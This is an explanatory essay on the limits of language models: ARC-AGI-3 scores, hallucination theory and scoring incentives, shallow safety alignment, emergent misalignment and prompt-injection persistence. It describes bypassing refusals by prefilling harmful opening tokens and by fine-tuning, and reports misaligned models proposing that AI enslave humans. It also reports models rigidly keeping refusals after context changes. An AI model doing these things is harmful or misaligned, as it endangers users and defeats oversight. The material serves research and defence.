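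In spring 2026 no leading model reached 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a model can make some progress and still score low. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of at least two games.

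ARC Prize used AI tools to search the models' written reasoning in 160 recorded games, and people checked the findings. In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out its purpose. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered by its fourth step that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target picture.

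The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. One game was about combining keys, but GPT-5.5 played it as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. GPT-4 similarly tended to replace an unlikely sentence with a likely one, but here GPT-5.5 based a whole plan on the familiar game.

Success could make matters worse by leaving a model's mistaken belief uncorrected. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level could be completed despite this mistake. On the next level, which required it to match shapes and push them, it kept clicking on targets and never recovered. As in Bhatia's puzzle and the taxi rides, reaching the goal was weak evidence that the model understood how it had done so.

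Software designed for a particular game could hide these weaknesses. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with such software and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* suggested that the spring results would support critics who regard language models as sophisticated pattern matchers. Within months, the scores had changed so much that critics needed new evidence for this argument.

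#### What the software remembers

A dispute over how much a model should remember between actions gave the first sign that the models were better than their scores. ARC Prize connects each model to the games through a program called a harness, which sends the model the game's current state and passes back its chosen action. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported much higher results when the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

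ARC Prize now publishes scores for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations, using features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for OpenAI's newest public model, which came out in September:

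| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's headline figure of 99.9 per cent and ARC Prize's like-for-like figure of 62.7 per cent therefore come from the same model with different memory. The 99.9 is also the best of six results within about three points of one another, so its lead over the 98.6 means little. Memory clearly mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness and no extra reasoning, well above its best with the Standard harness.

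The Standard harness is better for comparing models because they all work under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter figure is more informative for someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own software. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

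The result does not contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that models generalise better when they see less, because the tasks are different. An expression such as square(4) contains everything needed to solve it, but a player who forgets what the last twenty actions revealed no longer knows the rules of the game.

#### What ARC Prize claims for Astra

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in ability and says it has passed human parity on the test's own measure of efficiency. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. About 500 members of the public took part in the tests, and the comparison for each level included only those who completed it. Astra also took much better notes than earlier models. It recorded positions, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own,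 which is close to what GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to do.

But the organisation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove this. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, unlike most work outside a computer. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher view, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. That criticism seems too strong for this test, because ARC Prize says the extra features preserve and condense the model's own work rather than give hints about the games.

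A more serious concern is that Astra may already have been familiar with this type of game. It is unlikely to have memorised solutions, because ARC Prize does not publish the games Astra played. But ARC Prize had released example games in March and published a detailed account of how GPT-5.5 failed, which OpenAI says inspired its own study of the problem. Developers can train a model on thousands of similar games without seeing the test. That would still be a real gain in ability, but the score would then be weaker evidence of how Astra handles completely different kinds of problems. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its training for outsiders to tell whether this happened.

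### Which failures remain

As models have become more capable, some failures have shrunk much more than others. On Golsefid's altered word problems, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored distractions that badly affected GPT-4o mini. On ARC-AGI-3, the improvement took less than half a year. These results fit those for o1-preview, which did nearly as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones but still did worse when the right answer was unlikely text.

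Impossible questions are an exception. Golsefid also altered the word problems so that they had no answer. When essential information was missing, the four models recognised this 92 to 95 per cent of the time. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini detected it only 7 or 8 per cent of the time and otherwise calculated a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, detected it 47 per cent of the time. A language model judged these responses, and Golsefid did not check its judgments against people's, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the three stronger models' greater skill at arithmetic did not help them detect impossible premises, and may even have made them more likely to calculate.

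Damaged words are the other clear exception, since Claude Opus 4.5 was hardly more robust to them than much weaker models. The newest models in the tests of altered wording, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, date from 2025, so we don't know whether Astra's success with new games extends to badly typed questions. Doing well on hard problems doesn't guarantee that it does, as DeepSeek-R1's scores on competition mathematics and on a puzzle about friends showed.

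With the Standard harness, cutting Astra's reasoning effort from maximum to low reduced its score from 62.7 to 17.5 per cent and raised the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $38,000. Developers who choose a lower setting to save money may therefore not save any.

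## Why models answer confidently where their training data are thin

Language models tend to answer even when they lack a fact, much as most of those in Golsefid's test calculated answers to impossible problems. A plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence is usually called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

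The training text contains many birthdays, so a model learns that a date follows the words "was born on". If the text doesn't include a particular man's birthday, the model has no basis for choosing one date over another, and it minimizes its average loss by giving each day of the year a probability of about 1/365. When it writes an answer, it draws one of those dates, and the result has the same form as a date it has learned. This is an extreme case of the pull towards likely text, because the model has only its prior to rely on. "I don't know" would be a good prediction only if it often followed "was born on" in the training text, but people who write those words usually know the date.

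### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's errors in writing are tied to its errors in judging what is true. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. Then build a test in which half of the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training if we count a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. For any model,

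error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of misjudging a statement. Suppose the model gives a false statement a probability above 1/E. It writes the statement with that probability, but the test contains it with a probability of only 1/(2E), so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate on the test.

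Now suppose the model gives some true statements a probability below 1/E. If the model is calibrated, the statements below this cut-off have the same total probability under the model as in the training data. Few of them are true, and the model gives each true one little probability, so most of the total must go to false statements.

When a model has to give a person's birthday that was not in its training data, one date is true and 364 are false. If the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, it classifies them all as invalid. That is correct for every false date but wrong for the true one, which makes up half the test, so its classification error rate is 50 per cent. With δ at zero, the theorem implies that the model must write a wrong date at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 = 99.7 per cent of the time. It actually does so 364/365 of the time, which is also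 99.7 per cent.

Kalai and colleagues say that this argument covers any system fitted to the distribution of its training text, whether or not it writes one token at a time. That would include diffusion language models. These errors therefore differ from the failures on star graphs, where changing the objective could solve the problem.

### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance. The theorem uses only a weak version of calibration, measured by δ, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and the total that the training data give them. Next-token training tends to make δ small, because if the model gave these statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling that probability up or down would reduce the loss.

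A model can be calibrated without having learned the answer. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has no information about the person's birthday, but its calibration error, δ, is zero.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which the theorem permits because δ is large. If the training text always gives a date, this model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 where the text gives it 0, so δ is 1 and the theorem sets no minimum error rate. But such a model would predict its training text very poorly. The bound therefore applies most strongly to a base model, which has had only next-token training.

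### Facts that appear only once

To predict how often a base model will err, we need to know how often it will need a fact that is missing from its training text. Alan Turing estimated this kind of probability as the share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once. Suppose a collection contains 100 birthday statements. Eighty are about ten celebrities, and the other 20 are about 20 people who each appear once. By Turing's estimate, about 20 per cent of further birthday statements would be about people who don't appear in the collection.

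A calibrated base model should therefore get about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong, if people ask about birthdays as often as the text mentions them. The model may remember all 20 of the birthdays mentioned only once, but their number indicates how many others are missing from the text.

The exact theorem is more cautious. If s is the share of one-off facts and N is the number of training statements, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent

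error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20 per cent and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least 18 per cent with 100 million statements and at least 7.7 per cent with a million. With 10,000, the result sets no minimum. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum. With 100 million statements, its error rate would be at most about 20.1 per cent.

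The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is one way to write each fact, and that the facts follow no pattern. Relaxing the first two assumptions should make models err more. Patterns would reduce errors; for example, a model can often guess a person's nationality from their name. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), found no statistical reason for models to err on systematic facts. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of that paper's bound is uninformative once the training collection is large enough, though a further assumption removes the problem.

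The bound is more useful for explaining errors than for predicting their rate. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tried to fit exact coefficients for one-off facts and miscalibration, but these varied a lot with the model and the data, so they studied only the general relationship. Kalai and colleagues say the results largely support that relationship.

Thin data don't explain every false answer. Language models have often invented references, even though authors and publishers mention their publications in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. A model can also repeat a popular misconception, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes. In that case, the training data were plentiful but wrong.

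### What post-training does to calibration

GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar change in four families of small open models. Training on human or artificial preferences widened the gap between the models' confidence in their chosen options and their accuracy by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while their accuracy hardly changed.

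This miscalibration is harmful, but post-training can also produce a useful kind. A model that answers "I don't know" more often than that answer appears in its training text is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, and it makes fewer errors as a result. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several post-training methods have reduced hallucination, and their second claim is about why hallucination persists.

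### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing a falsehood.

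Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper that appeared in Nature, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column adds the score each model would get per 100 questions if a wrong answer lost three points.

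| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −210 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −46 |

The model o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Its lead in accuracy came from guessing. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini got 20.2 per cent.

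#### A scoring rule with a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t likely to be right, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75 per cent, that is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, so a model that is right with probability p can expect

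p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering. This is −1 when p is 50 per cent, zero at 75 per cent and 0.6 at 90 per cent, so answering pays only above 75 per cent. A threshold of 50 per cent calls for a penalty of one point, and 90 per cent calls for nine. Stating the rule matters because the right threshold depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry.

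In February 2026, the researchers tested whether ordinary scoring discourages improvements by giving four leading models a simple safeguard. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The error rates below come from subtracting each model's published net score (right minus wrong) from its accuracy, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
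|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and slightly more than two thirds of the errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score. This was true even with no penalty, because the models then used the comparison to pick the better answer instead of abstaining.

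The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have scored higher by abstaining from every question.

Small open models hardly respond to the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. An added instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent at a threshold of 75 per cent. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The wording of the instruction mattered much more than the threshold, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is taking into account its chance of being right.

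### How often current models answer wrongly

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, deducts one point for each wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, from law to software. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025 only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

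In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68 per cent right and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 46. It must have been wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, so it gave a wrong answer to more than two thirds of those it didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it got about 59 per cent right and only 5 per cent wrong.

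The scores depend heavily on the penalty. With a three-point penalty, Fable would score about 2 and Carbon about 45. Someone who can easily check each answer might still prefer Fable, since it answers more questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers. This rate can mislead when read alone. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the older question set, at 1 per cent. It can only have achieved this by leaving unanswered nearly every question it didn't answer correctly.

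Anthropic published the results of its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card, the model got 70.2 per cent right on a revised version of SimpleQA and gave wrong answers 12.1 per cent of the time on a multilingual test based on Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language.

### Are such errors inevitable?

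Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim that every computable language model must hallucinate. They number all the models and questions, then define the correct answers so that model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on. This shows very little about real questions, because nobody chose their answers to contradict a model. They also count "I don't know" as a hallucination.

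Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model makes infinitely many errors, but their proof fails as written. It assigns question k to the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model is still assigned only one question. A better numbering would repair the proof, but the objection about abstention would remain.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues, by contrast, that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not very useful. A useful model has to distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, and the results above show that even leading models do this imperfectly.

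Retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, changes the problem more fundamentally, because the theorem on one-off facts assumes that nothing in the prompt reveals the answer. If the prompt contains the obituary, the model only has to copy the date. But a search may find nothing, and some birthdays are not recorded anywhere. In those cases, a model still does better under ordinary scoring if it guesses.

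The bound also gives little information about the assistants people use, since post-training can make δ large. For these models, the explanation depends on the claim about tests, which has weaker support. Kalai and colleagues show that common scoring rules favour guessing and would penalise one safeguard. They did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, so they have not shown how much the tests contribute to the guessing.

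Training a model to abstain can also produce brittle behaviour. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75 per cent, which was not in its training examples, the model answered 1 per cent of the questions. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before each question, it answered at least 93 per cent of them.

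## Why safety training is brittle too

Refusing harmful requests is a learned skill, like abstaining in Moon's experiment, and it can be just as brittle. Developers teach it during post-training, but no set of examples covers every harmful request or every harmless request that resembles a harmful one, so the model has to generalise. It may generalise too little and comply with harmful requests unlike those in its training, or too much and refuse harmless requests that look similar.

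### Refusals that depend on the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares two small chat models, Llama-2 and Gemma, with the base models they were built from. Given 330 harmful requests, the Llama-2 chat model began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1 per cent. The base model had already learned from its training text that an answer that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to comply. Safety training can therefore get good results by teaching a model only how to begin its answers.

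To find out whether it had done so, the researchers took harmful answers that another model had written. At each position, they compared the probabilities that the chat model and the base model gave to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree:

D = sum over all tokens of p(chat) × ln(p(chat) / p(base))

Suppose there are only two possible continuations, one that refuses and one that doesn't, and the base model gives refusal a probability of 0.05. If the chat model gives it 0.95, the divergence D is 2.65. If the chat model gives it 0.07, D is 0.004. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Further into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

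The arithmetic of next-token prediction allows this:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token)

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model begins to comply multiplied by the probability that it continues once it has begun. If training pushes the first probability close to zero, the product is close to zero whatever the second is. Training rarely changes the second, because the example refusals people write don't begin by complying. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the rest of a harmful answer, so it never receives a low score for one.

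When Llama-2's chat version was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1 per cent of the time. Qi and colleagues trace several known ways around safety training to one weakness, because each works by getting past the first few tokens of the answer.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, can quickly undo this kind of safety. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After six updates to its weights, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and its predictions had changed most for the first few tokens. The model had given those tokens very low probabilities, so they had the highest loss and training corrected their predictions most strongly. Harmless data can also make a model less safe. Training Llama-2 to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful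 answers to 23.4 per cent, although the same data hardly affected Gemma.

### Training past the opening

The researchers propose training on answers that start badly and then recover. They built 256 examples, each from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and otherwise to refuse immediately. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers, to keep it useful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2's chat version.

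| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer 5 tokens under way | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful answer 40 tokens under way | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Requests tuned by an adversary | 36.5 | 18.4 |

The model became only slightly less helpful on ordinary requests. Its safety improved most in the first two tests, which closely resemble the new training examples, and least against an adversary who tunes the input. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the protection.

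A second remedy limits how far fine-tuning can change the opening. It multiplies the training signal for each token by

weight = 2 / (1 + (p(new) / p(old))^β)

where p(old) is the probability that the original chat model gave the token and p(new) is its current probability. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. For the second to fifth tokens, β is 2, so the weight is only 0.02 once a token is ten times as likely as before. After the fifth token, β is 0.1 and the weight would still be 0.89.

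After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time with this limit and 88.9 per cent without it. With the limit, the model learned to summarise conversations almost as well as without it, but its accuracy on mathematics problems was 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could impose such a limit. The limit doesn't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can leave it out.

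### When the safe action changes

A model can also follow a safety rule too rigidly. Suppose an agent notices heavy disk activity on a file server at the hour when a compression job normally runs. The cautious choice is to make a note and wait. A monitor then shows that the process behind the activity has scrambled over 4,000 files in 90 seconds. Waiting is now dangerous, and the agent should stop the process.

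Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested 12 models on 351 multiple-choice safety dilemmas, each with and without an update that changes the right answer. Their brittleness rate is

rate = P(keeps the old answer after the update | chose the right answer before it)

On dilemmas about limited resources, for example, Llama 3.1 8B answered 120 of 125 correctly before the update. Afterwards, it kept the old answer on 108 of those 120, or 90 per cent. This rate excludes cases where a model switches to a different wrong answer.

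As a control, the researchers wrote similar updates for 200 commonsense questions unrelated to safety. The average rate was 32.4 per cent on the safety dilemmas and 15.1 per cent on the commonsense questions. All 12 models had a higher rate on the safety dilemmas, but the gap ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Qwen3-32B to 55.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. With samples of this size, a gap of less than about seven points for a single model could be due to chance.

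The two sets are similar enough for a rough comparison. The safety dilemmas have four options, while half of the commonsense questions have three and half have five. This difference in the number of options matters little, since a model that guessed at random after the update would keep its old answer 25 per cent of the time on the safety dilemmas and about 27 per cent of the time on the commonsense questions.

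The quality of the updates matters more. People checked 88 of the safety updates and judged that 94.3 per cent changed the right answer. One researcher had spot-checked both sets, but the commonsense updates got no such formal review, only a further check by a language model on a sample of 30. If 5.7 per cent of all the safety updates failed to change the right answer, and every model rightly kept its answer on those, the safety rate would be six or seven points too high, which is less than half of the average gap. The instructions for writing commonsense updates also required an unambiguous answer. Choi and Kwon argue that this should have raised the commonsense rate, but clear updates are easier to follow, so the requirement probably lowered the rate.

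Another difference is that models have good reason to distrust a sudden message saying that a normally forbidden action is now right, because such messages resemble prompt injection. A language model classified 121 written failures and labelled 67 per cent of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 as openly distrustful, but only 3 per cent of those by nine other capable models. Choi and Kwon treat Claude's distrust as a fault because it never appeared on commonsense questions, but some of it may be sensible, since nobody gains by tricking a model about those questions. Choi and Kwon acknowledge that making models readier to accept updates could also make them easier to manipulate.

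Distrust can't explain the gap for most models. In 76 per cent of all failures, the response stated that the model would refuse that kind of action whatever the circumstances. Every model except Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged the update each time and still kept its answer, so these failures don't come from misreading the question.

Filters that check only an agent's proposed action can't catch such mistakes. In 24 further scenarios, including the one with the file server, three filters of this kind approved every harmful decision to wait or carry on. A language model that also saw the current state of the system caught all 24 and blocked none of the correct actions. But it received the same clues as the agent, and real monitoring may miss some of them.

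### Bad conduct that spreads

A model can also generalise too broadly from its training. In 2025 researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then wrote insecure code over 80 per cent of the time, as expected, but also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, for instance, it might propose that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers to a selected set of questions 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original GPT-4o. The figure for GPT-4.1, a newer model, was about 50 per cent. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

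Three controls narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. The effect was also absent when the code was just as insecure but the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore proposed that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the code.

The third control now seems less convincing. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the models in this control misbehaved a small fraction of the time when told that the user was teaching a class on cybersecurity. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found a significant effect in GPT-4.1 when the questions included similar cues. The stated purpose may therefore have limited where the bad conduct appeared without preventing the model from learning it.

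In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. One feature, which they called a toxic persona, became more active after training on bad examples. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. These interventions are better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

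On this account, a model can easily learn to write insecure code by strengthening a general character it already represents, and that character then affects its other answers. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained models on bad advice about health or car repairs, and when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. It doesn't depend on earlier safety training, since Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model. The account doesn't explain why some questions bring out the effect more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps predict how badly it will answer that question afterwards.

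In OpenAI's tests, training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the effect. But Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can leave the bad behavior in place for inputs that resemble the harmful training data. Even after training on 10,000 examples of good behavior, models trained on insecure code still misbehaved when a question contained programming cues.

Mixing good and bad examples had the same result. When 20 per cent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 per cent when it had to write its answer inside a code template. Another version was trained on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave no malicious answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were malicious when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The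 malicious behaviour had spread from recipes to conversation but was still tied to fish, so a standard safety test would have missed it.

### Good conduct only on the training tasks

Researchers have also built models that learn to behave well only on the tasks used in training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, started with a small model, Gemma 3 1B, and multiple-choice science questions labelled A or B. The questions were the same under both labels. They trained the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. The result was roughly a mixture:

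P(answer | question) = w × P(answer | question, Alice) + (1 − w) × P(answer | question, Bob)

At first w was about 0.5. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. Only Alice earned this reward, so the easiest way to increase it was to raise w. Accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero. Training on B had the opposite effect. Because the questions were identical, the model still had the ability to answer those labelled B, but it now almost always answered as Alice.

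In another version, the labels were years, and the characters refused questions from after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on questions from 2025 and then from 2026 fixed the failures for each year in turn, but accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. A model retrained on recent tasks to keep its conduct up to date could therefore still fail on the next ones.

Barzdukas and colleagues stress that their construction is artificial. The labels are explicit and the characters state their names, so the experiments show that such failures are possible but don't establish that they occur in ordinary training. The researchers also left out any character who answered everything, so training could not select one. Adding one might not be enough, because it would earn the same reward as Alice on questions labelled A, which is another case of underspecification. The researchers prove for an idealised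 mixture that whichever of the two starts with more weight keeps gaining weight relative to the other.

### Safety training in newer models

Experiments on open models show that safety training can affect later parts of an answer than it did in Llama-2. *FalseReject* (2025) trained three model families on written reasoning about harmless requests that look harmful. On such requests, this training affected the models' answers further past the start than the developers' own chat training did. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages, which reduced the likelihood of unsafe text about three times as much as a standard method did. The gain was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded.

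*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow stronger as a harmful answer continues, so software could check for them at any point in the answer.

These methods show what is possible, but they aren't evidence of what the leading developers now use. The original weakness still concerns researchers. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) says that safety behaviour that depends on a few positions is usually a vulnerability, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites several studies that found safety behaviour concentrated in a small share of a model's components.

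The context tests give mixed evidence on whether recent commercial models are less brittle. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 had brittleness rates of 17 to 23 per cent on safety dilemmas, well below the 38 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, also from 2026, had a rate of 44 per cent.

Emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models and stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, so greater ability does not protect against it. Safety training may help in some cases. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers, o3-mini with its usual safety training became less malicious than a version without it. But when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of bad advice, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference.

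## Security design for models that an attacker can steer

The attacks on image classifiers and KataGo showed that average accuracy is a poor guide to security, because an attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail and reuses them. An engineer who expects attacks needs to know how hard such inputs are to find and how much damage the system can do when it fails.

Persistence alone defeats most filters. Suppose that a filter stops 99 per cent of attacks and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

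P(at least one gets through) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 99.3 per cent chance in 500. A program can send 500 emails in a few minutes. This probability of at least one success in k attempts is called pass@k, and the defender has to stop every attempt to keep the attacker out. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, concludes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that in application security "99% is a failing grade".

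Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Independent attempts would have given 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100. Some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts on them added little.

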